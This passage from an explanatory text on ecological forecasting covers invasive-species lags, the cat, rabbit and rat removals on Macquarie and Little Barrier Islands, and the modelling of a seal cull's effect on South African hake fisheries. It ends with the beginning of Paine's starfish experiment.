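The 2% is probably too low. Robeck's method can detect a lag only after it has ended, so it counts species still in their lag as having none. The researchers conclude that a species' present status predicts its future poorly.

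Managers cannot easily tell which species to watch. In Larkin's data, woody plants had the shortest lags, although he had expected short-lived herbaceous plants to. The traits he tested explained little of the variation. A plant's behaviour in one country does not reliably predict its timing in another. Of the 1,292 species that Robeck and colleagues followed in more than one region, 58% had a lag in some regions but not others, 30% never had one and 12% always did. Removing a species would be easiest during its lag, because there are few individuals. Larkin suggests putting species on an approved list only once they are well past their expected lag, with a longer probation for those likely to have long ones.

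The European Union's plant health assessors now build the lag into some of their forecasts. In *Pest risk assessment of Leucinodes orbonalis for the European Union* (2024), they estimated that if this moth, whose caterpillars feed on aubergines and related plants, became established, it would spread at about 2.3 km a year after a lag of about 34.5 years (90% range 4.8–92.2 years). Fifty years after its arrival, the moth would be 36 km from its starting point on the central estimates. With the shortest lag in the range it would be 104 km away, and with the longest it would not yet have begun to spread.

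## Removing cats from Macquarie Island and Little Barrier Island

When managers remove an introduced species, they also need to forecast how the remaining species will respond. Conservation agencies removed feral cats from two islands to protect seabirds. On Australia's Macquarie Island, rabbits then multiplied and stripped much of the vegetation, although ecologists disagree about how much of this was due to removing the cats. On New Zealand's Little Barrier Island, rats became more destructive, and the breeding success of one petrel species fell by about 70% before managers removed the rats too.

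### Cats, rabbits and a virus

Macquarie Island is 34 km long and lies about halfway between Australia and Antarctica. Tussock grass and large leafy herbs cover much of it. Sealers brought cats by about 1820 and rabbits, for food, in the 1870s. Ship rats and mice arrived by accident. The plants had evolved without grazing animals. In 1960, two researchers who studied the rabbits' effects declared the grassland "doomed to destruction".

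Poisoned oats did little to control the rabbits, and neither did the myxoma virus, which managers first released in 1966. The virus causes myxomatosis, a disease that kills rabbits, but it needs a carrier to spread between them, and the island apparently had none. In 1968 managers introduced the European rabbit flea. They spent ten years spreading it around the island, then released a second strain of the virus in December 1978.

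Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014), in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore*, estimated the number of rabbits from monthly counts on fixed two-hectare plots. A thermal camera detected about 2.3 times as many rabbits as observers with binoculars, so they raised the older counts to match. They estimate that the population peaked at about 355,000 in June 1977, fell to 20,000–30,000 within ten years of the virus's release, and stayed there until the mid-1990s. In 2009 the Australian Antarctic Division, which runs the island's research station, used a lower peak of 130,000, but its figures show a similar collapse.

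According to the Division, the cats had fewer rabbits to eat and switched to native seabirds, so an eradication programme began in 1985. But cats were already a serious threat to the birds before the virus arrived. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) cites an estimate from the early 1970s that cats killed 60,000 burrowing seabirds a year. The parks service stepped up the hunt in 1998 with federal money and killed the last cat in 2000.

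Rabbits had begun to increase slowly in the mid to late 1990s. After 2000 they multiplied much faster, reaching about 222,000 in late 2005. In 2009 Dana Bergstrom of the Antarctic Division and six colleagues argued that removing the cats had caused the outbreak. They combined rabbit counts with vegetation plots and satellite images, and found tall, complex vegetation reduced to short lawns or bare ground. In innovations report's *While the cat's away*, Bergstrom estimated that nearly 40% of the island had changed by 2007, and that almost 20% had changed moderately or severely.

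### The dispute over the rabbit outbreak

In *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* (2009), Dowding, Murphy and colleagues accepted that rabbits had caused severe damage but called the Bergstrom group's modelling flawed. Dowding's co-author Springer worked for the Tasmanian parks service, which had removed the cats. Dowding's team attributed the rabbit outbreak to some combination of four factors: fewer releases of the virus, plentiful food after 20 years of regrowth, the loss of the cats, and climate. Autumns were warmer than average in four of the six years after 2001, which may have helped young rabbits survive.

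Their main objection was that the Bergstrom group's models recorded the virus only as present or absent, and so treated it as equally effective whenever it was present. Supply of the virus became irregular in 1999, and the laboratory produced the last batch in October 2000. That batch expired in April 2002, but managers kept using it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Blood samples from 2004 also showed that many living rabbits had antibodies, so the disease may have been killing fewer of those it infected.

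Dowding and colleagues also doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Rabbits became established when cats were already on the island, and their numbers peaked in the 1970s, when cats were still common. When the Bergstrom group included the counts from before 1978, the virus and rainfall were the best predictors of rabbit numbers, and the presence of cats was significant only if they left the virus out.

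The following table shows why the two causes are hard to separate. The rabbit numbers are Terauds and colleagues' estimates.

| Period | Cats | Virus | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | Present | Not yet effective | Peak of about 355,000 |
| Mid-1980s to mid-1990s | Present, but hunted | Released almost every year | 20,000–30,000 |
| 2001–06 | Gone | Expired and running out | Peak of about 222,000 |
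| 2007–10 | Gone | None released | About 136,000 by 2010 |

The virus was never in full use after the cats were gone, so their effects on rabbit numbers are hard to separate. The fall in numbers after 2005 doesn't help separate them, because the rabbits had probably run short of food.

The two sides also disagreed about what the cats ate. The Bergstrom group calculated that the cats could eat 4,000–13,700 rabbits, which was most or all of those on the island by the counts they used. Dowding and colleagues replied that this ignored breeding, since just 2,000 surviving females, at 19.3 young each, would produce almost 40,000 young a year. But births alone don't settle the question, because most of those young must die for the population to stay level. If cats ate 13,700 of 40,000 young, they would account for about a third of the deaths.

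The cats may have been able to control the rabbits only when there were few of them. Suppose that cats ate 13,700 rabbits a year, and that without cats the rabbits would increase by 20% a year, roughly their rate in 2000–05. Cats could then hold down any population below 68,500 (13,700/0.2), but a larger one would grow faster than they could eat it. Terauds and colleagues also describe the rise after 2001 as fivefold in five years, which is 38% a year and would lower the threshold to about 36,000. At either threshold, the cats could have held the population at its 1980s level but not at its 1970s level. If they ate only 4,000 rabbits a year, the thresholds would be 20,000 and 10,500, and the cats probably could not have held the population at either level.

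Dowding and colleagues themselves suggested that the myxoma virus may have reduced the rabbits to the point where cats could control them. It may also have made the rabbits easier to catch, since infected rabbits go blind but remain active. The researchers knew of no evidence for or against this idea. If it is correct, the loss of either the cats or the virus could have set off the outbreak.

Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied the same year in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. They argued that the early rabbits could establish themselves because the cats had abundant seabirds to eat. By 1997 the seabirds were depleted and rabbits were the cats' only major food. This fits poorly with the Antarctic Division's account that cats switched from rabbits to seabirds, unless the switch was brief.

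They also refitted their models to data from 1991–2006, using the number of rabbits that managers had shot each year with air-gun pellets soaked in the virus. They set this number to 1 for each year after the virus expired. With one set of counts, the absence of cats added 0.165 to the predicted base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers, which corresponds to 46% more rabbits. With a set that included extra plots on the coast, it added 0.248, or 77% more. The researchers attributed about 20,000 extra rabbits to the removal of the cats with the first set and 40,000 with the second. The virus had a statistically significant effect only with the first set, and they described that effect as small.

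However, that small effect is for a single hit. Each hit lowered the logarithm by 0.00034, so about 485 hits a year would have cancelled the effect of losing the cats. The researchers' chart of yearly hits has a scale up to 1,600. If managers had been hitting several hundred rabbits a year before the virus expired, then in the model, losing the virus would account for about as much of the outbreak as losing the cats.

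Another weakness of the cat variable is that it changes only once, from present to absent. Any other lasting change at about the same time, such as the regrowth of the vegetation, could be mistaken for an effect of the cats. The first increase in rabbit numbers gives the Bergstrom group some support, because it began while managers were hunting cats but before the virus supply failed. Removing the cats probably contributed to the outbreak, but the counts are not enough to show how much. Five years later, Terauds and colleagues described both explanations without choosing between them.

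### Whether managers had foreseen the risk

The 1996 plan for removing the cats included a warning that rabbits might increase, a budget for the virus, and rabbit control as one of its goals. Bergstrom and colleagues replied that the warning took up a single sentence. The plan dealt mainly with a different risk, that controlling rabbits but not cats would drive the cats to eat the remaining seabirds. Other researchers at the time assumed that the vegetation would keep recovering.

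The managers had therefore identified the link between cats and rabbits but relied on the virus to keep the rabbits down. They did not foresee that its production would stop. They learned this around the time they killed the last cat, but did not begin planning to eradicate the rabbits until late 2004, and the governments did not commit the money until June 2007. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that managers would have acted sooner if they had expected removing the cats to have a large effect.

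Bergstrom's group also suggested that one programme covering several species might have cost less than removing them one at a time. Dowding and colleagues disagreed, because nobody had a method for eradicating rabbits and rodents from so large an island when the cat programme began. Even when planning for the later operation began, the largest islands where anyone had tried to eradicate ship rats and mice covered 1,000 and 800 hectares respectively, compared with Macquarie's 12,785. The parks service had intended since 1991 to deal with rabbits, rats and mice once suitable methods existed, so removing the cats did not create that cost.

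Removing the cats later would also have harmed the birds. Dowding and colleagues report that cats had contributed to the extinction of two land birds found only on Macquarie and to the threatened status of six seabirds. Grey petrels bred on the island in 2000 for the first time in more than 80 years, and Cape petrels bred there for the first time on record.

### Removing the rabbits, rats and mice

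Managers chose to remove the three remaining mammals together because the same poisoned bait would work on all of them. Before the operation, Ben Raymond, Bergstrom and colleagues explored its possible outcomes with a qualitative model, which used the pattern of interactions between species and did not need precise measurements of their strength. According to Pyper, in *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight*, the model supported the expected recovery of tussock grass and seabirds. But mice survived in nearly half of the scenarios that targeted all three species, partly because rats suppress mice, so removing rats would help any surviving mice. ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* adds that the operation could also allow two introduced birds, redpolls and starlings, to increase, which might then affect invertebrates and plants.

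Helicopters began spreading bait in June 2010, but bad weather grounded them, and managers stopped for the year after covering about 8% of the island. Scavenging birds, especially skuas and giant petrels, had died after eating poisoned carcasses. In February 2011 managers released rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, which infects only rabbits, so that most of the rabbits would die and decay before the next baiting. The virus killed an estimated 80–90% of them. Helicopters then baited the whole island at least twice between May and July. Springer reports that workers found 0.11 carcasses per hectare in 2011, compared with 0.93 per baited hectare in 2010.

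Hunters with dogs killed the last 13 rabbits, including a litter of four, by November 2011. Between August 2011 and March 2014, the hunters and the monitoring teams that followed them covered more than 92,000 km. They found no rabbits after November 2011 and no surviving rats or mice, and the parks service declared success in April 2014. The operation cost about A$20 million against a budget of A$24.7 million. Mice survived in many of the modelled scenarios but not on the island. This does not prove the model wrong, because the model showed only a risk that they would survive.

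The poison harmed the skuas first, and then they lost the rabbits, which had been one of their main foods. Managers had anticipated some deaths in their environmental impact statement, and according to Springer they expected the population to settle at a lower level. IMAS's *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island* describes the short-term impact as substantial but says that skuas now show strong signs of recovery.

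By 2014, botanists had recorded substantial regrowth of the tussock grass and large herbs, and several petrel species were breeding more successfully. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island albatrosses breed easier after rabbit eradication* later reported that the vegetation had recovered rapidly where albatrosses breed. The island still needs protection from new arrivals. Workers found mouse droppings in cargo delivered after the baiting, and in 2014 inspectors in Hobart caught a mouse in the cargo area shortly before a supply voyage.

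### Cook's petrel on Little Barrier Island

On Macquarie, the cats disappeared as the virus was failing. On Little Barrier Island, managers removed cats and Pacific rats 24 years apart, so the effect of each is easier to identify. The island, also called Te Hauturu-o-Toi, covers 3,083 hectares off northern New Zealand. The rats arrived with early Māori settlers, and Europeans brought the cats in the nineteenth century. The cats wiped out several of the island's bird populations, including the last one of North Island snipe.

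Cook's petrel is a seabird that nests in forest burrows and lays one egg a year. Imber, West and Cooper (2003), in *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)*, report that it now breeds on only three islands. Managers removed the cats from Little Barrier between 1977 and 1980 and expected the petrel to be one of the species that benefited, because there was direct evidence that cats ate it. The forecast did not account for the rats, which eat petrel eggs and chicks and which the cats had been eating.

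Mesopredator release occurs when a middle-ranking predator, or mesopredator, increases after the predator that suppressed it is gone. Prey that both predators eat may end up worse off. Removing cats reduces the total loss of eggs and chicks only if the cats were taking more than the additional rats will.

*Spatial heterogeneity of mesopredator release within an oceanic island system* (Rayner, Hauber and colleagues, 2007) compared the petrel's breeding success before and after each removal. According to the NZ Herald, 32% of breeding burrows produced a fledged chick when the island had both cats and rats, but only 9% did after the cats had gone. After managers eradicated the rats in 2004, success rose to about 60%, according to Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats*.

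Rayner and colleagues studied two high sites and one low one, and found that the petrels' breeding success fell less at the low site after the cats had gone. Griffiths, Bell and colleagues (2019) explain in *Costs and benefits for biodiversity following rat and cat eradication* that rats became more numerous at higher elevations. About 90% of the petrels nest there, so a study limited to the lower slopes would have missed most of the damage. At high altitude, breeding success averaged 5% before the rat eradication and about 60% in the following season.

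Conditions at sea also affect a seabird's breeding success, so a single before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence. Here the petrel's success fell after one removal and rose after the other. It also rose to 90% on Whenua Hou, another of its breeding islands, after managers removed the rats there. Officials had this evidence when they assessed the plan to remove Little Barrier's rats in 2002, and they correctly predicted that the petrel would benefit.

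Lower breeding success does not necessarily mean that the petrels declined faster after the cats were removed, because cats also kill adults. If we assume that half of all fledged chicks survive to breed, each adult would produce 0.08 new breeders a year at 32% breeding success (0.32 × 0.5, shared between two parents) and about 0.02 at 9%. If the cats had been killing more than about 6% of the adults each year, removing them would still have improved the population's growth rate. The Herald reports only that removing the cats failed to reverse the petrel's decline.

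Griffiths and colleagues think cats would probably have eliminated the black petrel from Little Barrier Island if they had remained. After managers removed both cats and Pacific rats, at least 11 native vertebrates and one native invertebrate became more abundant. Fifteen of 34 plant species had significantly more seedlings than on comparison islands. Researchers also found the New Zealand storm petrel, a bird they had thought extinct.

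### How often removals have such effects

Griffiths and colleagues report more than 1,000 successful eradications of invasive vertebrates worldwide. Nobody appears to have counted how many of these allowed another pest to multiply. *Cat Gets Its Tern* reports that removing cats from islands has clearly helped seabirds, but in some cases rats then multiplied and hampered the recovery. In 2009 Bergstrom described the Macquarie study as one of only a handful to show that removing an invasive species can set off a chain of effects that harms an ecosystem.

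Few severe releases are known, which suggests that they are uncommon, but many islands have had too little monitoring to detect them. Even on Little Barrier, which researchers have studied since the 1960s, nobody monitored the bats before, during or after the eradications. Skink numbers apparently fell after the cats were removed and before the rats were, and the cause is unknown.

Removing cats also does not inevitably increase rat numbers. Petrels began to return to Macquarie soon after the cats were gone, although rats remained for another 11 years. Bergstrom's group calculated that removing the cats spared 36,600 rats and 103,000 mice, but Dowding and colleagues objected that the calculation ignored the rodents' breeding and that there was no evidence cats had been limiting their numbers.

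When an island has several pests, managers have to decide which to remove first. On Macquarie, reducing the rabbits before removing the cats may have increased predation on seabirds, and removing the cats while rabbits remained probably helped the rabbits. Removing every pest at once avoids a period in which one benefits from the absence of another, but it requires a method that works on all of them. Australia's Christmas Island began eradicating cats in 2010 and planned to eradicate black rats afterwards. *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* considers whether the rats could increase in the meantime and eat more of the eggs and chicks of red-tailed tropicbirds, which nest on the ground.

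Removing all the introduced mammals from an island may still allow a native predator to increase. Managers eradicated ship rats from several New Zealand islands in the early 2000s. The rats had been eating the eggs or chicks of the weka, a flightless native bird that preys on seabird nests. *Effects of a native avian predator (weka; Gallirallus australis) and colony density* reports that 62% of sooty shearwater nests succeeded at two sites with weka, compared with 81% at three sites in 2003, before the rats had gone. The researchers caution that they can conclude little from two breeding seasons, because conditions at sea change the shearwaters' success from year to year.

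## Predicting what a seal cull would do to a fishery

Fur seals off southern Africa both harm and help the hake they eat, just as the cats on Little Barrier Island both harmed and helped the petrels. Fishermen have long wanted fewer seals so that they could catch more hake. In the 1990s the ecologist Peter Yodzis counted millions of routes by which seals could affect hake, and calculated that a cull was more likely to reduce the total catch of fish than to increase it.

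### The argument for a cull

The South African fur seal breeds on the coasts of Namibia and South Africa, next to profitable fisheries. Wickens, Japp and colleagues (1992), in *Seals and fisheries in South Africa*, put the population at no more than 2 million, of which about 600,000 fed in South African waters. Fishermen had petitioned the government as early as 1901 to reduce the seals on an island at Mossel Bay because catches had declined. The population grew after a census in 1972, and so did calls for a cull. In 1990 pressure from animal rights groups halted sealing, and the government then suspended the commercial hunt for two years to allow more research.

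The argument for a cull is that seals eat hake, so killing seals leaves more hake for people. The gain depends on how much hake the seals eat, and estimates differ widely. Wickens and colleagues estimated that in South African waters between 1980 and 1989, seals took on average 2% of the hake consumed by predators and fisheries, while the fisheries took 9%. If the fisheries caught all the hake that seals had been eating, their catch would rise by about a fifth, before allowing for the growth of the spared fish or for other animals that might eat them first. But FAO's *Models for an ecosystem approach to fisheries* cites a 1995 estimate that seals off the west coast eat about as much hake as fishers land, which by the same reasoning would mean a doubled catch. The two estimates cover different areas, which may explain part of the gap.

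Seals also affect hake indirectly. The fishery takes two species, a shallow-water hake and a deep-water hake, and large shallow-water hake eat small deep-water ones. Seals are thought to feed mainly in shallow water, so a cull could increase the number of shallow-water hake, which would then eat more young deep-water hake. A cull could also leave more food for hake, because seals and hake both eat anchovy. According to *Some initial thoughts on the potential use of MICE for informing targets* (Cochrane and Coetzee, 2025), anchovy make up a quarter of the seals' diet and 30% of the diet of large shallow-water hake.

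Wickens and colleagues had already called the argument for a cull simplistic in 1992. They noted that seals eat at least 28 species, many of which eat or compete with one another, so one part of the fishing industry might gain at another's expense. They also warned that fish stocks naturally fluctuate so much that the effect of a cull would be hard to detect. This would also make it hard to check whether the forecast behind the cull had been right.

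Yodzis tried to include all the routes at once. His 1998 food web for the Benguela, the cold current system that supports these fisheries, had 29 species or groups of species and 203 feeding links. He later counted more than 28 million routes of eight links or fewer between seals and hake. Since he could not measure the strength of every link exactly, he drew plausible values at random many times and calculated the effect of a cull each time. Some simulated culls helped the fisheries, but for all the fished species combined, a loss was more likely than a gain.

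Yodzis (2001), in *Must top predators be culled for the sake of fisheries?*, described people as one more top predator competing with the others for food. He thought the attention and data the question had attracted gave ecologists a rare chance to test their theories on a large, complex system.

### How to calculate the effect of a cull

A cull that managers keep up every year is a press perturbation, a sustained change to one species, as opposed to a single shock such as a harsh winter. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, describe experiments of this kind, in which researchers keep adding or removing one species and record how the others respond. The calculation starts from the Lotka–Volterra equations of the first section, extended to any number of species:

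dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(rᵢ + αᵢ₁N₁ + αᵢ₂N₂ + …)

Here Nᵢ is the abundance of species i, rᵢ is its growth rate when all the species are very rare, and αᵢⱼ is the effect that each individual of species j has on that growth rate. At equilibrium the bracket is zero for every species. Suppose that the abundances then change by small amounts x₁, x₂ and so on. The bracket becomes αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + …, and Nᵢ is still close to its equilibrium value, Nᵢ*, so:

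dxᵢ/dt = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + …, where Aᵢⱼ = Nᵢ*αᵢⱼ

The numbers Aᵢⱼ make up the community matrix, A. Each row is for a species that feels the effects, and each column is for a species that causes them. If people also add or remove individuals at a constant rate p, the equation for all the species together is dx/dt = Ax + p. In the long run the abundances stop changing, so 0 = Ax + p, and therefore:

x = −A⁻¹p

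The entries of A are direct effects only. Each entry of −A⁻¹, where A⁻¹ is the inverse of A, is the total long-run effect that a press on one species has on the abundance of another, through every route in the web. The formula holds if the community would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance and if the press is small. A cull that removed most of the seals would not meet the second condition.

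A small example includes seals, hake and one predatory fish. The seals eat hake with strength b and the predatory fish with strength d. The predatory fish eats hake with strength a and gains from it with strength c. Let h and f be the changes in hake and in the predatory fish, in units that make each species' effect on its own growth equal to −1. If managers hold the seals one unit below their old level, then:

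dh/dt = −h − af + b

df/dt = ch − f + d

Setting both rates to zero, the second equation gives f = ch + d. Substituting this into the first gives:

h = (b − ad)/(1 + ac)

The matrix method gives the same answer. The press is b on hake and d on the predatory fish, and the part of the community matrix that covers these two species is:

| Effect on | of hake | of predatory fish |
|---|---|---|
| Hake | −1 | −a |
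| Predatory fish | c | −1 |

The negative inverse of this matrix has first row (1, −a) and second row (c, 1), both divided by 1 + ac. Multiplying the first row by the press gives (b − ad)/(1 + ac).

In the numerator, b is what hake gain when fewer seals eat them, and ad is what they lose because fewer seals also means more predatory fish. The denominator reduces the response in either direction, because extra hake feed extra predators. With a = 0.5, b = 0.4, c = 0.2 and d = 0.6, hake rise by (0.4 − 0.3)/1.1, or 0.09. If d is 1.0 instead, hake fall by 0.09. The food web is the same in both cases, so a diagram of who eats whom is not enough to predict whether hake will rise or fall.

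Even a trial cull could give the wrong answer if it were too short. The table below shows the change in hake over time for both cases, calculated from the two equations. One unit of time is how long a small disturbance to hake alone takes to shrink to 37% of its original size.

| Time since the cull began | Change in hake if d = 0.6 | Change in hake if d = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.17 | +0.12 |
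| 2 | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| 3 | +0.13 | −0.03 |
| 4 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| 6 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Long run | +0.09 | −0.09 |

Hake increase at first in both cases because they benefit immediately from fewer seals, while the predatory fish take time to multiply. Where d is 1.0, researchers who stopped monitoring at time 2 would conclude that the cull had worked.

### What imprecise measurements can predict

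Ecologists rarely know the strength of a link as exactly as the example assumes. Yodzis (1988), in *The Indeterminacy of Ecological Interactions as Perceived Through Perturbation Experiments*, asked what they could predict if they knew each direct interaction only to within an order of magnitude. He found that they often could not tell whether a press would increase or decrease a species in the long run, or which interactions would have the largest effects. Such imprecise data would therefore be a poor guide to which species are keystones, meaning those with a large effect relative to their abundance.

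Suppose that the measured strengths in the three-species example are those of the first case, in which hake rise, but that the true value of each could lie anywhere in a tenfold range around the measurement. For b, this range is from about 0.13 to 1.26. If all proportional errors in that range are equally likely, the probability that hake rise is 59%. Narrowing each range to twofold raises the probability to 79%. The two estimates of how much hake the seals eat compared with what the fisheries catch differ more than fourfold, so the uncertainty about b alone is large.

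Yodzis also warned that short observations of a press are useless for estimating its long-term effects. Attayde and Hansson report his rule of thumb that a press should last at least twice the generation time of the longest-lived prey species.

Attayde and Hansson tested how predictable the effects of a predator were. In August 1997 they hung eight plastic enclosures in a lake, each holding about 3 cubic metres of water, and put three small perch in each of four. After 14 and 28 days they compared the growth of the algae and zooplankton with and without fish. They paired every fish enclosure with every control, which gave 16 estimates of each effect, and used the spread of these estimates to simulate 10,000 more. They counted an effect as positive or negative only if the probability of that direction was at least 90%.

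Most of the effects did not pass this test. The alga *Ankyra* had the strongest negative median response of any group at both dates, but the direction of that response was undetermined because the enclosures differed so much. Attayde and Hansson point out that a conventional test would find no significant effect in such a case, and that ecologists might then wrongly conclude that the species do not interact. The interaction may be strong but vary from place to place.

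Predictions were more reliable for broad groups than for individual ones. Total algae increased with fish at both dates, although the direction of the effect was unclear for many of the genera. The effects were also easier to predict after 28 days than after 14. Yodzis's rule would require waiting several months in this system, so the experiment provides little evidence about the long-run response.

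If the strengths of the interactions are unknown, a forecaster can still work from their signs alone, meaning which species each interaction benefits or harms, much as Ben Raymond's group did for Macquarie Island. In 2002, Dambacher, Li and Rossignol developed a way to do this by counting the positive and negative terms in the formula for each response and dividing the difference by the total. In the seal example, b is a positive term and ad a negative one, so the score is zero and the method makes no prediction. If the seals ate three such predatory fish that did not affect one another, there would be one positive term and three negative ones. The score would be 2 out of 4, and the method would predict a decline in hake. In simulations, predictions with scores of about a half or more usually had the right sign.

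Counting gives every term the same weight, so the method would be wrong if the seals took very large numbers of hake and few of the predatory fish.

In 2011 Novak and colleagues used real and simulated webs of different sizes to compare predictions based only on the signs of interactions with predictions based on imprecise measurements of their strengths. On average, even poor estimates of strength gave better predictions than signs alone. But in webs with as few as about 25 interactions, an eighth as many as in Yodzis's Benguela web, the estimates already had to be quite precise, because errors along the many indirect routes quickly made the predictions unreliable.

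### When large food webs are easier to predict

Other researchers concluded that larger food webs can be more predictable if the strengths of their links follow a pattern. In 2009 Berlow and colleagues simulated 600 food webs of 10–30 species in which feeding rates depended on body size, as metabolic theory suggests. When they removed each species in turn, they could predict the effect on any other species fairly well from the total weight of both populations and the body size of the species removed. On average the predictions were better in larger webs.

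Iles and Novak offered an explanation in 2016. When body size governs feeding, a larger food web has many weak links and a few very strong ones. A disturbance fades as it passes along the weak links, so a few strong effects dominate the result, and imprecise measurements are enough to predict its direction. This is compatible with the 2011 study, which Novak also worked on, because adding species makes prediction harder if their links could have almost any strength, but may make it easier if body size limits the possible values.

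It is uncertain whether the Benguela satisfies this condition. Real diets also depend on where animals feed and what food is available. Cochrane and Coetzee note that the diet of African penguins at two colonies changed greatly between 1989 and 2021. Berlow's relationship worked in the field for interactions that were mainly about feeding, and its errors helped to identify other kinds of interaction, such as competition for space. Anyone applying it to seals and hake would first have to show that feeding accounts for most of the effect.

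In some networks, the sign of one species' effect on another can be predicted without knowing the strengths of the interactions. Giordano and Altafini showed in 2017 that this is true of mutualistic networks, in which every interaction benefits the species involved. If managers increase one species, it helps its partners, which help theirs, and no route has a negative effect. The same holds when the species form two camps and interactions are helpful within each camp but harmful between them, because all the routes between any two species then have the same sign.

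Food webs do not belong to this class, because a predator harms its prey while the prey helps its predator. Particular responses may still have a fixed sign. In the seal example, if seals ate only the predatory fish, b would be zero, and hake would always decline after a cull. Giordano and Altafini also provided a computer test that can check any network for responses whose sign stays the same as the interaction strengths vary. Managers could use such a test to learn in advance which of their forecasts depend on measurements.

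### A smaller model of seals and hake

Yodzis included as many species as he could. In 1991 a workshop in Cape Town proposed the opposite, a "minimum realistic model" that included only the species likely to have important interactions with the one of interest. Punt and Butterworth built the first in 1995. According to FAO, it covered the two hake species, seals, a combined group of other large predatory fish, and the fishery, which together caused more than 90% of hake deaths. The model followed each hake species by age in half-year steps, so that large hake could eat small ones.

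Cochrane and Coetzee report that reducing seal numbers had a minimal effect on the fishery in the main version of this model, and could even harm it. The result barely changed when Punt and Butterworth varied most of the uncertain values, but FAO notes that it did depend on how much deep-water hake the seals ate. This amount corresponds to b in the three-species example, with deep-water hake as the prey and shallow-water hake as the predatory fish. The original assumption that seals feed mainly in shallow water was therefore critical, and FAO recommends checking it against newer data.

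The model's predictions also depended heavily on how often large hake eat. Punt and Leslie studied the stomachs of hake caught in surveys between 1988 and 1994 and concluded that the largest ate only about once every ten days. Without this low feeding rate, the model implied that the sustainable catch would rise without limit the harder people fished, because removing large hake saved so many small ones from being eaten. One of the modellers called this version a "perpetual-fishing-machine".

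The predicted effect of a cull also depends heavily on how the remaining seals would feed. Some models assume that each predator always eats its full ration, so halving the number of seals halves what they eat. Others assume that predators compete for the limited part of the prey that is within reach, so the remaining seals eat much of what the culled seals would have eaten. FAO notes that models of the first type probably overestimate how much a fishery would gain from a cull, and that a common model of the second type probably underestimates it. Running both could therefore give rough upper and lower limits on the gain.

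Yodzis tested how much of his food web a modeller could leave out by removing the weaker links and recalculating the outcomes. According to FAO, leaving out links that made up less than 10% of both the predator's diet and the total consumption of the prey made little difference. When he raised the threshold above 10%, the predictions became unreliable. In 2000 he suggested that the omitted routes through the web, although weak individually, could have a strong effect together.

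This rule would not necessarily justify leaving out the seals' predation on hake, even if it is only 2% of the total, because hake could still make up more than 10% of the seals' diet. Punt and Butterworth's model covers 90% of hake deaths, but it may still miss important routes by which a cull could affect the fishery, because it leaves out what the hake eat, including the anchovy that seals also eat. Both models nevertheless cast doubt on the benefits of a cull. Their agreement is some evidence because they differ so much in structure, although both rely on what researchers knew about diets in the same ecosystem.

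### Ensembles of models fitted to data

A forecaster can keep every set of link strengths that fits the evidence, rather than choosing one, and simulate the intervention with each. The share of this ensemble that predicts an increase estimates the probability of one. Yodzis's distribution of outcomes was an early version, based on plausible ranges for each link. More recent ensembles also use counts of the animals over time.

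Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020), in *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, tested how well this works. They simulated 1,000 ecosystems of two to nine species, so they knew the true interaction strengths and the true outcome of any intervention. For each ecosystem, they simulated 20 years of monitoring, with counts every one, two or four years and errors of 10%, 20% or 40%. They fitted models to these counts without access to the true strengths, and used the models to predict what would happen ten years after managers eradicated one predator. They counted a forecast as correct if it correctly predicted whether the other species would be more or less abundant than without the eradication.

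Even with the poorest monitoring, the forecasts got the direction right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When Adams and colleagues gave the models the wrong food web, in which every species ate all the species at lower levels of the food chain, accuracy fell but stayed above 65%. Reducing the error in the counts from 40% to 10% improved the models more than counting every year instead of every four years.

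Forecasts of the size of the change were much less certain. For 100 ecosystems with the same layout, monitored every year with 10% error, the typical uncertainty in a species' predicted abundance after an eradication was 21%, but for some species it was over 200%. The difference between acting and not acting was about as uncertain as either outcome alone, perhaps because many of the ecosystems were already settling towards equilibrium and the eradication pushed them away from it. Adams and colleagues had expected the difference to be easier to predict.

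They argue that managers should use such models without waiting for precise ones, since a decision may need only the direction of the effect. This is reasonable if the alternative is a verbal forecast that ignores indirect effects. But a coin toss is a low standard, and a forecaster who assumed that the prey of an eradicated predator would increase might also be right more than 50% of the time, at least for the species that the predator ate directly.

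The simulated ecosystems were also easier to predict than real ones because they followed the same kind of equations as the models, had no random variation in weather or breeding, and contained only feeding interactions. Adams and colleagues call this a best case. A real fishery would also have the natural fluctuations that Wickens and colleagues expected to hide the effect of a cull. At 70% accuracy, three in ten forecasts would still have the wrong sign.

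Many ecosystems have no 20-year counts. For these, modellers often keep only the sets of interaction strengths that let all the species coexist stably, because the real species do coexist. Very few random sets pass this test in large food webs, so the search is slow. In 2024 Vollert, Drovandi and Adams published a faster method that cut the time for one case from 108 days to six hours, making it practical to build ensembles for larger webs.

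Speed does not make the assumption of coexistence correct, and the same three researchers have argued for replacing it with knowledge of the particular ecosystem. The assumption is especially risky in forecasts that involve an introduced species, because the community may still be far from any equilibrium. An ensemble for Flathead Lake limited to models in which kokanee, lake trout and opossum shrimp all persisted would have excluded what actually happened.

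## Removing one starfish species from a rocky shore

Natural fluctuations would make the effect of a seal cull hard to detect, but on a rocky shore an ecologist can remove a predator by hand and count the species that remain. Robert Paine of the University of Washington began doing this in 1963 with the ochre starfish, *Pisaster ochraceus*. Without the starfish, mussels took over the rock and the number of larger species fell by almost half.

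### Paine's experiment

Space on the rock limits most of the animals that live fixed to a rocky shore. In *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, Paine (1966) proposed that predators keep many species on a shore by stopping any one of them from taking all the space. He tested this at Mukkaw Bay, Washington, where the starfish *Pisaster* eats barnacles, mussels and chitons (flattened molluscs that graze on algae).

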